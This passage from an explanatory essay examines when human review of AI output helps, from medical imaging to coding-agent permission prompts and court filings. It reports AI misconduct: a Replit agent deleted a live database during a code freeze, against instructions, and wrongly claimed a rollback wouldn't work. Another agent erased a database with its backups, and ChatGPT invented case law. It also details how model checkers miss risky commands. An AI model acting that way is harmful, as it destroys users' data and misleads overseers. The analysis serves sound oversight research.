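| 10% | 1,000 | 345 | 645 |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 110 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 53 | 56 |

Review removes e × s errors and adds (1 − e) × f. The two are equal when:

e = f / (s + f)

Reviewing every case therefore adds more errors than it removes once the AI's error rate falls below 0.7% if reviewers catch 70% of its errors, or below 1.2% if they catch 40%. When the AI is already 99.9% accurate, reviewers who catch 70% of its errors help only if they wrongly change fewer than one in 1,400 of its correct answers. Even reviewers who never change a correct answer must catch 90% of the errors to raise accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99%.

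The heart-sound study allows a rough estimate of how often physicians catch the AI's errors and how often they override its correct answers. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so the physicians' accuracy of 58% was also their catch rate. In the first block, they must have overridden between about 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one error. If they caught it 58% of the time, the false override rate was 16%, and review would help only when the AI was wrong more than 21% of the time. This fits the results, in which the physicians did worse than the AI when its error rate was 10% and better from 40% upwards, though at those higher rates they would have done better still by ignoring it.

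All this counts every error equally. A missed heart murmur may leave a sick patient untreated, while a false alarm may only lead to an ultrasound scan. If an AI error that gets through costs M and a false override costs F, review does more good than harm when:

e × s × M > (1 − e) × f × F

If doctors catch 70% of the AI's errors, and an AI error does 20 times as much harm as a false override, the AI error rate above which review is worthwhile falls from 0.7% to 0.036%, or one error in 2,800 cases. Reviewing a 99.9% accurate system would then be worthwhile, even though it would leave five times as many errors as there would be without review. If a false override does five times as much harm as an AI error, the threshold rises to 3.4%. A team can also review only the answers where an error would do a lot of harm, such as "normal" results.

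Checking also takes reviewers' time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI's drafts. Checking a draft takes 5 minutes on average and fixing an error takes 10, but an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. Checking therefore saves time only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below that level, someone has to check 352 drafts and find no errors. The model does not include false overrides, which would raise the threshold.

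In the same model, a better AI reduces the errors that get through only once its error rate falls below the threshold. Above the threshold, a worker who checks only as much as is worthwhile responds to a better AI by checking less, so the work gets faster but no more accurate. A worker who thinks the AI makes only a tenth of its actual errors can save 12 minutes per task and still lose 33.5 minutes overall once the errors come back. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers rather than people. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

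A catch rate of 70% may be optimistic for people. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials in which scientists reviewing papers did about as well. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and in the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. With a catch rate of 30%, the 100 errors in the example would become 120.

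### How wrong advice changes a reviewer's answer

How often reviewers catch the AI's errors depends partly on how strongly its answers influence them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

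| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. The exact figures may not carry over to clinics, since a product that gave wrong suggestions for 30% of scans would be unusually bad. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial also deferred much less, recalling only 39% of the women in the group the AI rated highest-risk.

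A later experiment found a similar pattern with false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the inexperienced readers rated the scans "unremarkable" in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. This suggests that enough experience can protect a reader completely, but each group had only three readers.

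People may also correct the same error differently depending on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to regrade one piece of student work each. The work came with a grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI. Depending on the work, this grade was three points too low or three points too high. A list showed which answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair grade by adding up the marks.

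When the grade was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI group was 22% further from the fair grade. When the grade was too high, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

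The teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when the AI was strict, perhaps because strictness looked like competence. This extra deference was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or were confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. The wrong grade itself mattered more than whether it was attributed to the AI or a colleague. Even teachers who attributed the grade to a colleague closed only about half of the three-point gap, even though the task required little more than counting.

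### Rare errors are easy to miss

As an AI improves, its reviewers see fewer errors, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a baggage-screening experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which the share of dangerous items that people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. With these included, about 1% of the scans showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 scans in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.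 All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

The two settings also differed because the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a test. But motivation probably doesn't explain the result, since the patients in the clinic seemed real.

False alarms were also less common in the clinic, at 20% of the healthy scans compared with 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be due to chance. In 1,000 scans of which ten show cancer, radiologists would miss 1.8 more cancers at the clinic's rates than at the laboratory's, but raise 69 fewer false alarms. The clinic's rates are therefore better unless a missed cancer is more than about 38 times as bad as a false alarm, which many people would say it is.

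*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same shift. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they say one is present, but their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changes. Professionals were not significantly less affected than novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

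Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets, and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Mind wandering would be a different problem from excessive caution, and asking people to be more suspicious wouldn't solve it.

These experiments involve objects in pictures rather than mistakes in an AI's answers, so they are indirect evidence about reviewers. If reviewers behave similarly, the formula is too simple, because s and f both fall as e falls. Reviewing a very accurate AI would then be less harmful than the table suggests, because reviewers would make fewer false overrides, but they would also catch fewer of its errors.

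### Losing practice

Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

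If a reviewer's catch rate fell by the same fifth, from 70% to 55%, about 95 of the 100 errors in the earlier example would remain after review, instead of 80. But the study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop it found.

By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had learned with AI scored better on later quality measures than those who had learned without it. This study was also retrospective, and it covered only six endoscopists. Both findings could be true, since an AI that points out growths might teach a beginner what to look for while making an experienced doctor less watchful.

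### Are two better than one?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. *Humanwashing* (2026) notes that working together brought gains where the AI was no better than the people, so improving the AI can make a useful partnership harmful.

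The review formula predicts much the same. When the AI is often wrong, a reviewer has many errors to catch and few correct answers to change by mistake. The experiments are older than today's models, but the warning is more relevant now because newer models are more often better than the people who check them. But "better than either alone" is a demanding standard. A hospital might reasonably accept a doctor and an AI who together do slightly worse than the AI alone if the doctor prevents the worst errors.

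A more recent experiment compared teams checking whether social-science results could be reproduced. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, found that teams with AI help did better than AI-led teams, but no better than teams without AI.

People who are less accurate than an AI can still improve the result if they don't make the final decision. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) collected separate judgments from people and machines and combined them with a formula that gives confident judgments more weight. Adding a person improved the result even on BrainBench, a test on which language models significantly outperform human experts. An unsure person has little influence under this method, whereas an ordinary reviewer can override the AI on a weak hunch.

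### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Because wrong suggestions sway people, an obvious remedy is to have them decide before seeing the AI's answer. This didn't help in the heart-sound study, but other evidence is more favourable. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before deciding for themselves. In the German screening study, radiologists also judged each scan first, and the AI's later warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

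Having doctors judge first may work better when the AI alerts them only to a serious disagreement, as it did in that study. In the heart-sound study, the physicians saw the AI's answer every time and often gave up correct judgments. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure this explains the results.

A hospital that records doctors' first judgments can also track how often they disagree with the AI. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own and make mistakes independently of the AI. They would disagree with a 90% accurate AI on 26% of recordings, and with a 60% accurate one on 44%. A doctor who sees ten recordings might not notice the difference between three disagreements and four, but a hospital that collects 1,000 judgments would almost certainly notice the change. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy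 doctors to detect malfunctions.

A third person can then settle the disagreements. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that an AI agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and that a third check of the rest found errors in both. How well this works depends on how accurate the third person is. If the AI is wrong in 1% of yes-or-no cases and the first person, independently, in 5%, they disagree on 590 of 10,000 cases. The AI is right in 84% of those. A third person who settles 95% of them correctly would leave about 35 errors, compared with 100 for the AI alone. One who settles less than 84% correctly would leave more errors than the AI alone.

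### Explanations, confidence scores and training

In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations meant to help people see when an AI is wrong did not significantly improve the accuracy of clinicians using a deliberately biased AI. The clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with the AI's predictions alone and 63.9% of the time with explanations added, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

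Explanations may be more useful when people find out whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. People working with AI tended to do better than the better of the person or the AI alone when they got both explanations and feedback on outcomes, but worse when they got explanations without feedback. Other differences between the studies could explain this pattern, so the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

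Pointing reviewers to the evidence can help them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing court cases that a creditor wins because the debtor doesn't respond. The assistant cited the case documents. Reviewers who used it made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance owed, 48% fewer on the debtor's address and 47% fewer on the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing. They were also 24% to 34% faster.

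A citation makes an answer quicker to check, but an explanation can make it only sound more convincing. In Lijo's model, making errors easier to find is one of the few changes that reduce both the errors that get through and the total cost. But the court study compared reviewers with and without the assistant, so it doesn't show how often they caught the assistant's mistakes.

Showing reviewers how confident the AI is can make them less careful. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident. This saves time when the AI is confident and right, but it makes confident errors harder to catch. People also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated their own judgment. A reviewer can therefore put in too little effort to catch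 some errors and still overrule correct answers out of overconfidence. Using confidence to decide which cases people review, as the post office does, avoids part of this problem because reviewers don't have to see the confidence score.

Training alone doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested for this bias. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to spot a language model's errors. Each diagnosed six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors, and these errors still influenced their diagnoses. Everyone in the trial had received the training, so the result doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done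 worse. In other research, short training courses for scientific reviewers improved their error detection only modestly.

### Planting known errors

If people miss errors because they are rare, a team can make errors more common by adding some on purpose. Airports already do something similar, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Scanners insert fake weapons into the images of passengers' bags, then notify the screener that the weapons were fake.

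Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the 250 real displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either spread out or in one block, helped the students find more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms.

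In another experiment, the students searched for both T and O. When the planted letters were mostly one of the two, the students improved mainly at finding that letter. A team reviewing an AI would therefore need to plant errors that resemble the AI's real ones, and the team can do that only for failure modes it knows about.

The benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback itself. This helps explain why Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on every case makes people miss rare targets more often. Nearly every time, people learn that nothing was there, which reminds them how rare the targets are.

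In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and Caplin (2026) found support for the idea in a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. One in five of the real images showed a blast, an immature blood cell that can be a sign of leukaemia. People missed fewer blasts when the images they got feedback on were a balanced mix of those with and without blasts, and also when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Rewards may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned more than common ones.

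Many other remedies have failed. According to Becker and colleagues, misses of rare targets remained a problem when researchers made people wait before answering or showed them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven approaches and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. False alarms also rose in that experiment, which for an AI's reviewer would mean more false overrides. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen, so a team that can afford a second reader may not need planted cases.

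Planting errors adds fairly little work. If an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, adding 1,000 cases with known errors gives reviewers 10% more work and raises the share of errors in the queue from 1% to 10%. The team must make sure that no planted error reaches a customer or patient, and that the extra practice doesn't lead reviewers to reject more correct answers.

Planted cases also let a team measure s and f before it decides whether review is worthwhile. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate on errors of that kind is probably between 60% and 79%. The false override rate takes more work to measure because it is much smaller. If reviewers wrongly change five of 1,000 answers known to be correct, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. With a 70% catch rate, the AI error rate above which review helps would then be somewhere between 0.2% and 1.6%. A team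 whose AI is wrong 1% of the time therefore couldn't tell whether its reviewers were removing more errors than they added.

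## Coding agents that ask permission

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes software by editing files and running commands. Unlike an AI whose diagnosis a doctor checks before treating the patient, a coding agent can do damage before anyone checks its work. One wrong command can delete a company's data. Makers of these agents therefore use permission prompts, which stop the agent before a risky action and show the user the command to approve or refuse.

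### The deleted database at SaaStr

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent did this during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change the live system, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

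SaaStr's own account, *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Replit's software couldn't enforce it, so the agent never had to stop and wait for an answer. SaaStr also hadn't realised that the development and live versions of the app shared a database.

Within 72 hours, Replit announced that it would separate the development and live databases, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent now has access only to a read-only copy of the live database. It can still change the structure of the development database, for example by deleting a column, and publishing the app applies that change to the live one. The publishing screen therefore flags changes that could remove data,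 lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval.

This is a much stronger safeguard than the warnings, because an agent that fails to follow an instruction still can't write to a database it has no permission to change. SaaStr pointed out that the new release still didn't enforce a code freeze.

### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

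Users who approve nearly every command may still be checking each one carefully, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 97% of them. But many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either started a session that way or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text commands that can do almost anything on a computer.

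Experienced users approve more automatically and also step in more often. Blockchain News summarises a study of this that Anthropic published in February 2026:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent's actions are all approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

The experienced users in the first row, who had used Claude Code for at least 750 sessions, seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stopping it when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, interprets the change as a steady build-up of trust, though some users may have preferred fewer prompts from the start. Users can also trust an agent more than the evidence justifies, because agents don't behave the same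 way on every run, and a few dozen sessions without problems are little evidence about rare disasters. Watching works only if the user is looking at the right moment and the damage is slow enough to stop.

### One dangerous command

To find out how well people review the prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

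They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automatic checker, a language model that judges each action in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review the commands that the checker allowed would have added very little. People refused 15% of the commands the checker blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Together they would have caught 89.6%.

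The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands, refusing about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same.

The 13.6% catch rate is probably lower than developers would achieve on their own projects, since the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. Anthropic also benefits if customers agree to see fewer permission prompts, and it reports that business users of the checker submit about 25% more code changes. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

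Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use when it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose the checker may have been doing safer work.

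### Fewer questions, some of them missing

Anthropic calls the arrangement with the checker auto mode, and in August 2026 made it the default on most of its individual and team plans. An action passes through up to four steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later in the version history.
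2. A fast model looks at everything else and answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If it says block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If the answer is still block, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed those so that the agent's justifications couldn't sway its decision.

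Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The fast model alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 cases. With the second look, false blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. (With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.)

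Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions that need a check, and ten of them are dangerous. At those rates, and with people catching 13.6%, the choices look like this:

| Who decides | Safe actions questioned or blocked | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| A person, on every action | 9,990 | 8.6 |
| The fast model alone | 849 | 0.7 |
| The fast model and the second look | 40 | 1.7 |

The second look prevents about 800 false blocks but lets through one more dangerous action. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the action destroys. A person would also find the final list of 48 blocked actions far easier to review, because one in six is dangerous instead of one in 1,000, and people are better at finding things that turn up often. A team with something valuable to protect could therefore send all 48 to a person instead of back to the agent.

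In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. In a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, the checker missed 81% of the risky actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The miss rates of 11%, 17% and 81% differ mostly because some sets of cases were harder than others, so a team can't assume that any of them applies to its own work.

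*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani) describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, called Auto-review, which passes approvals to a separate reviewer agent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its testers' results. Those testers were clicking through routine prompts, and someone who gets one question a week, about a live database, is in a very different position. Nobody seems to have measured how much better that person does.

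### The argument from Amazon

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and senior engineer at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that human approval is not the gold standard companies think it is. He said people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who react to every alarm on their first day but stop responding after weeks of false ones (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*).

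Amazon instead holds the person who deploys an agent responsible for whatever it does. Each agent has its own identity in the logs, a maximum set of permissions, and fixed rules against destructive actions. Brandwine also says that agents behave much better when the refusal explains why an action would harm the live system, but he gives no figures.

Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, which customers can expand much faster without a person approving every step. That's a reason to want evidence from elsewhere, and the testers' drop from 17% to 5% is what Brandwine's argument predicts. (Anthropic has much the same commercial interest, unfortunately.)

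Responsibility also doesn't stop an accident. It gives people a reason to limit an agent's permissions beforehand, but if they do that badly, they find out when the data is gone. Amazon still uses human review too. After a series of outages, it required senior engineers to review more of the changes made with AI help, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal page. The two positions are compatible, since a senior engineer reviewing a finished change makes far fewer decisions than someone approving every command.

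### Does oversight wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further than Brandwine in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that overseeing agents also erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to get a task done while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People who stop doing the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. If developers also train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward output that is easy to approve, and the next version will be harder to oversee.

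The first part is well supported, but the evidence for lost skill comes mostly from other fields and self-reports, and nobody has yet measured the predicted training loop. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual, which leaves a gap in the evidence about working developers.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, and existing evidence bears on several:

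- **Breaks and rotation.** If fatigue caused the whole decline in Anthropic's experiment, a perfectly timed break would bring a tester back from catching 5% to catching 17%. That would triple the catch rate and still miss five dangerous commands in six.
- **Planted errors.** These help people find rare targets in pictures. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest using a missed one as a signal that the reviewer needs a break. With permission prompts this would hardly work, because fresh testers missed 83% and tired ones 95%. Nearly everyone would be on a break.
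- **Deciding before seeing the agent's proposal.** The evidence from doctors is mixed, and a developer can't very well write down each command in advance.
- **Reviewing a batch of related actions together.** Claude Code's users refuse 3% of single commands but reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may reject a plan just because they want something else, so this isn't a catch rate, but they are clearly reading the plans.
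- **Separating the roles.** The person who approves shouldn't be the one who benefits from finishing quickly. Code review already works this way when a colleague reads the change.

Batches and separate roles therefore look more promising than breaks for this job. Mitchell and colleagues don't claim that any one remedy is enough, and they warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

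### Reviewing the finished change

Programmers normally submit a finished change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Among the 564 of 802 developers in the data who were active in at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests later reverted, or undone, did not rise.

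This looks like a good case for keeping people at the end of the process and letting agents work freely until then. But human review shrank over the same period:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's total pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The study can't show whether the revert rate held steady because the remaining human review was enough, because AI reviewers replaced people well, or because human review had never prevented many reverts.

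Reverts are also a narrow measure, because they require someone to notice a problem and choose to undo the whole change instead of patching it. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses other defects, outages, and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for pull requests overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones from AI. They did find that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse but may have suffered in ways they couldn't see, which seems right.

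Human code review has declined at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Human reviewers looked at about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. For both kinds, reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per line by June 2026 as in early 2024. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that those who used AI reviewers had no less trouble keeping up.

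A human reviewer stopped the most serious action in the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 incident report. One success doesn't show how often reviewers catch such actions, but preventing a single disaster can justify a lot of time spent on review.

### Where to put the person

Each place for the reviewer suits different errors.

| What the person checks | Errors the person can catch | Errors that get past |
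|---|---|---|
| Every action | Any command that looks dangerous, before it runs | Harm from several steps that each look harmless, and most dangerous commands once approval becomes a habit |
| Only irreversible actions | Deletions, payments, messages and releases | Faulty code, and any action that the system wrongly treats as reversible |
| The finished change | Wrong logic, security holes and poor design, before release | Damage the agent did while working |
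| A sample afterwards | Recurring failure modes, including unknown ones | Everything outside the sample, and harm already done within it |

The agent deleted SaaStr's database before there was a change to review, so a reviewer of finished changes could not have prevented the deletion. A person approving single commands is unlikely to notice that 40 reasonable edits add up to a security hole. A team therefore probably needs one person to approve irreversible actions and another to review the finished change, with a random sample to check for what both miss. Approving every action adds the most work and, according to Anthropic's figures, catches few problems.

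### Undo, backups and limited permissions

Suppose a permission prompt takes ten seconds of a developer's time, worth 20 cents, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If the developer catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands, asking is worthwhile only when a dangerous command does more than about $1,470 of damage. Deleting a database might cost $50,000, which would justify asking, unless the team can restore it in an hour for $100. Being able to restore it is also a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. This calculation leaves out that each extra prompt reduces the attention people give to the others, which is another reason to ask less.

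Undoing the agent's changes restored Lemkin's data, and Replit has since added more ways to undo changes. *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, by Brewster and Chávez, describes instant copies of files and databases that make an agent's changes reversible. Neon, which has supplied databases to Replit, typically keeps up to seven days of history. Users can return to any moment in that period, but they may be unable to reverse an error they notice later.

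Backups don't protect data from a coding agent that can delete them too. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (lifeof_jer), a company founder describes how a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in a single call to the hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for a user to interrupt. A backup in a separate account that the agent couldn't access would have survived.

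Limited permissions prevent the deletion, and they work equally well on the first command and the thousandth. But they make the agent less useful, since some tasks require changing a live system. They also can't prevent bad code in the places where the agent is allowed to write.

Undoing an action doesn't help once an outsider has read a leaked password. Anthropic designed its checker never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who still wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

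## Rules that require a person to check

Anthropic and Amazon could decide for themselves when a person has to approve an agent's actions. In courts, medicine and many public services, the law decides. But "a person must check" can mean very different jobs:

| Rule | Who checks | What that person has to do | How failures come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | Whoever signs the document | Make sure that every citation is real and accurate | The other side or the judge looks up a case |
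| Utah's acne pilot | A physician | Approve the first 100 prescriptions, review the next 400 afterwards, then check a weekly sample | The physician disagrees with the AI |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Someone the system's user appoints | Be able to understand, monitor, override and stop the system | The user monitors the system and reports serious incidents |

### Invented citations in court filings

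Lawyers who sign a court filing vouch for what it says about the law. In US federal courts this also applies to people who represent themselves, and a judge can punish anyone who signs without making reasonable checks.

The duty to check applies whether or not AI was used. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court removed two invented cases from a criminal appeal brief and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. The lawyer said no generative AI had written that section of the brief, and the court didn't determine where the cases came from, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

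The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in 2023, which Damien Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases* describes in detail. A man was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and his lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, with quotations. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, his lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations.

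The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them for refusing to correct the mistake as well as for making it. They had checked ChatGPT's output against more of its output. Looking up a single case in court records would have exposed the problem.

The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would deter other lawyers, but he later called that hope naive (Willison, 2025). Charlotin's database of hallucinations in legal filings had 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026).

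New cases seem to be slowing down. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the quarter. The later figures will probably rise, because Charlotin finds many cases late. The database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November, but at an even pace only about 700 of the cases counted for 2026 would fall in that period, so many of the additions must have been earlier cases. AI use grew over the same months. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The number of cases per AI-assisted filing has therefore probably fallen faster than the total number of new cases.

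### What the count can't show

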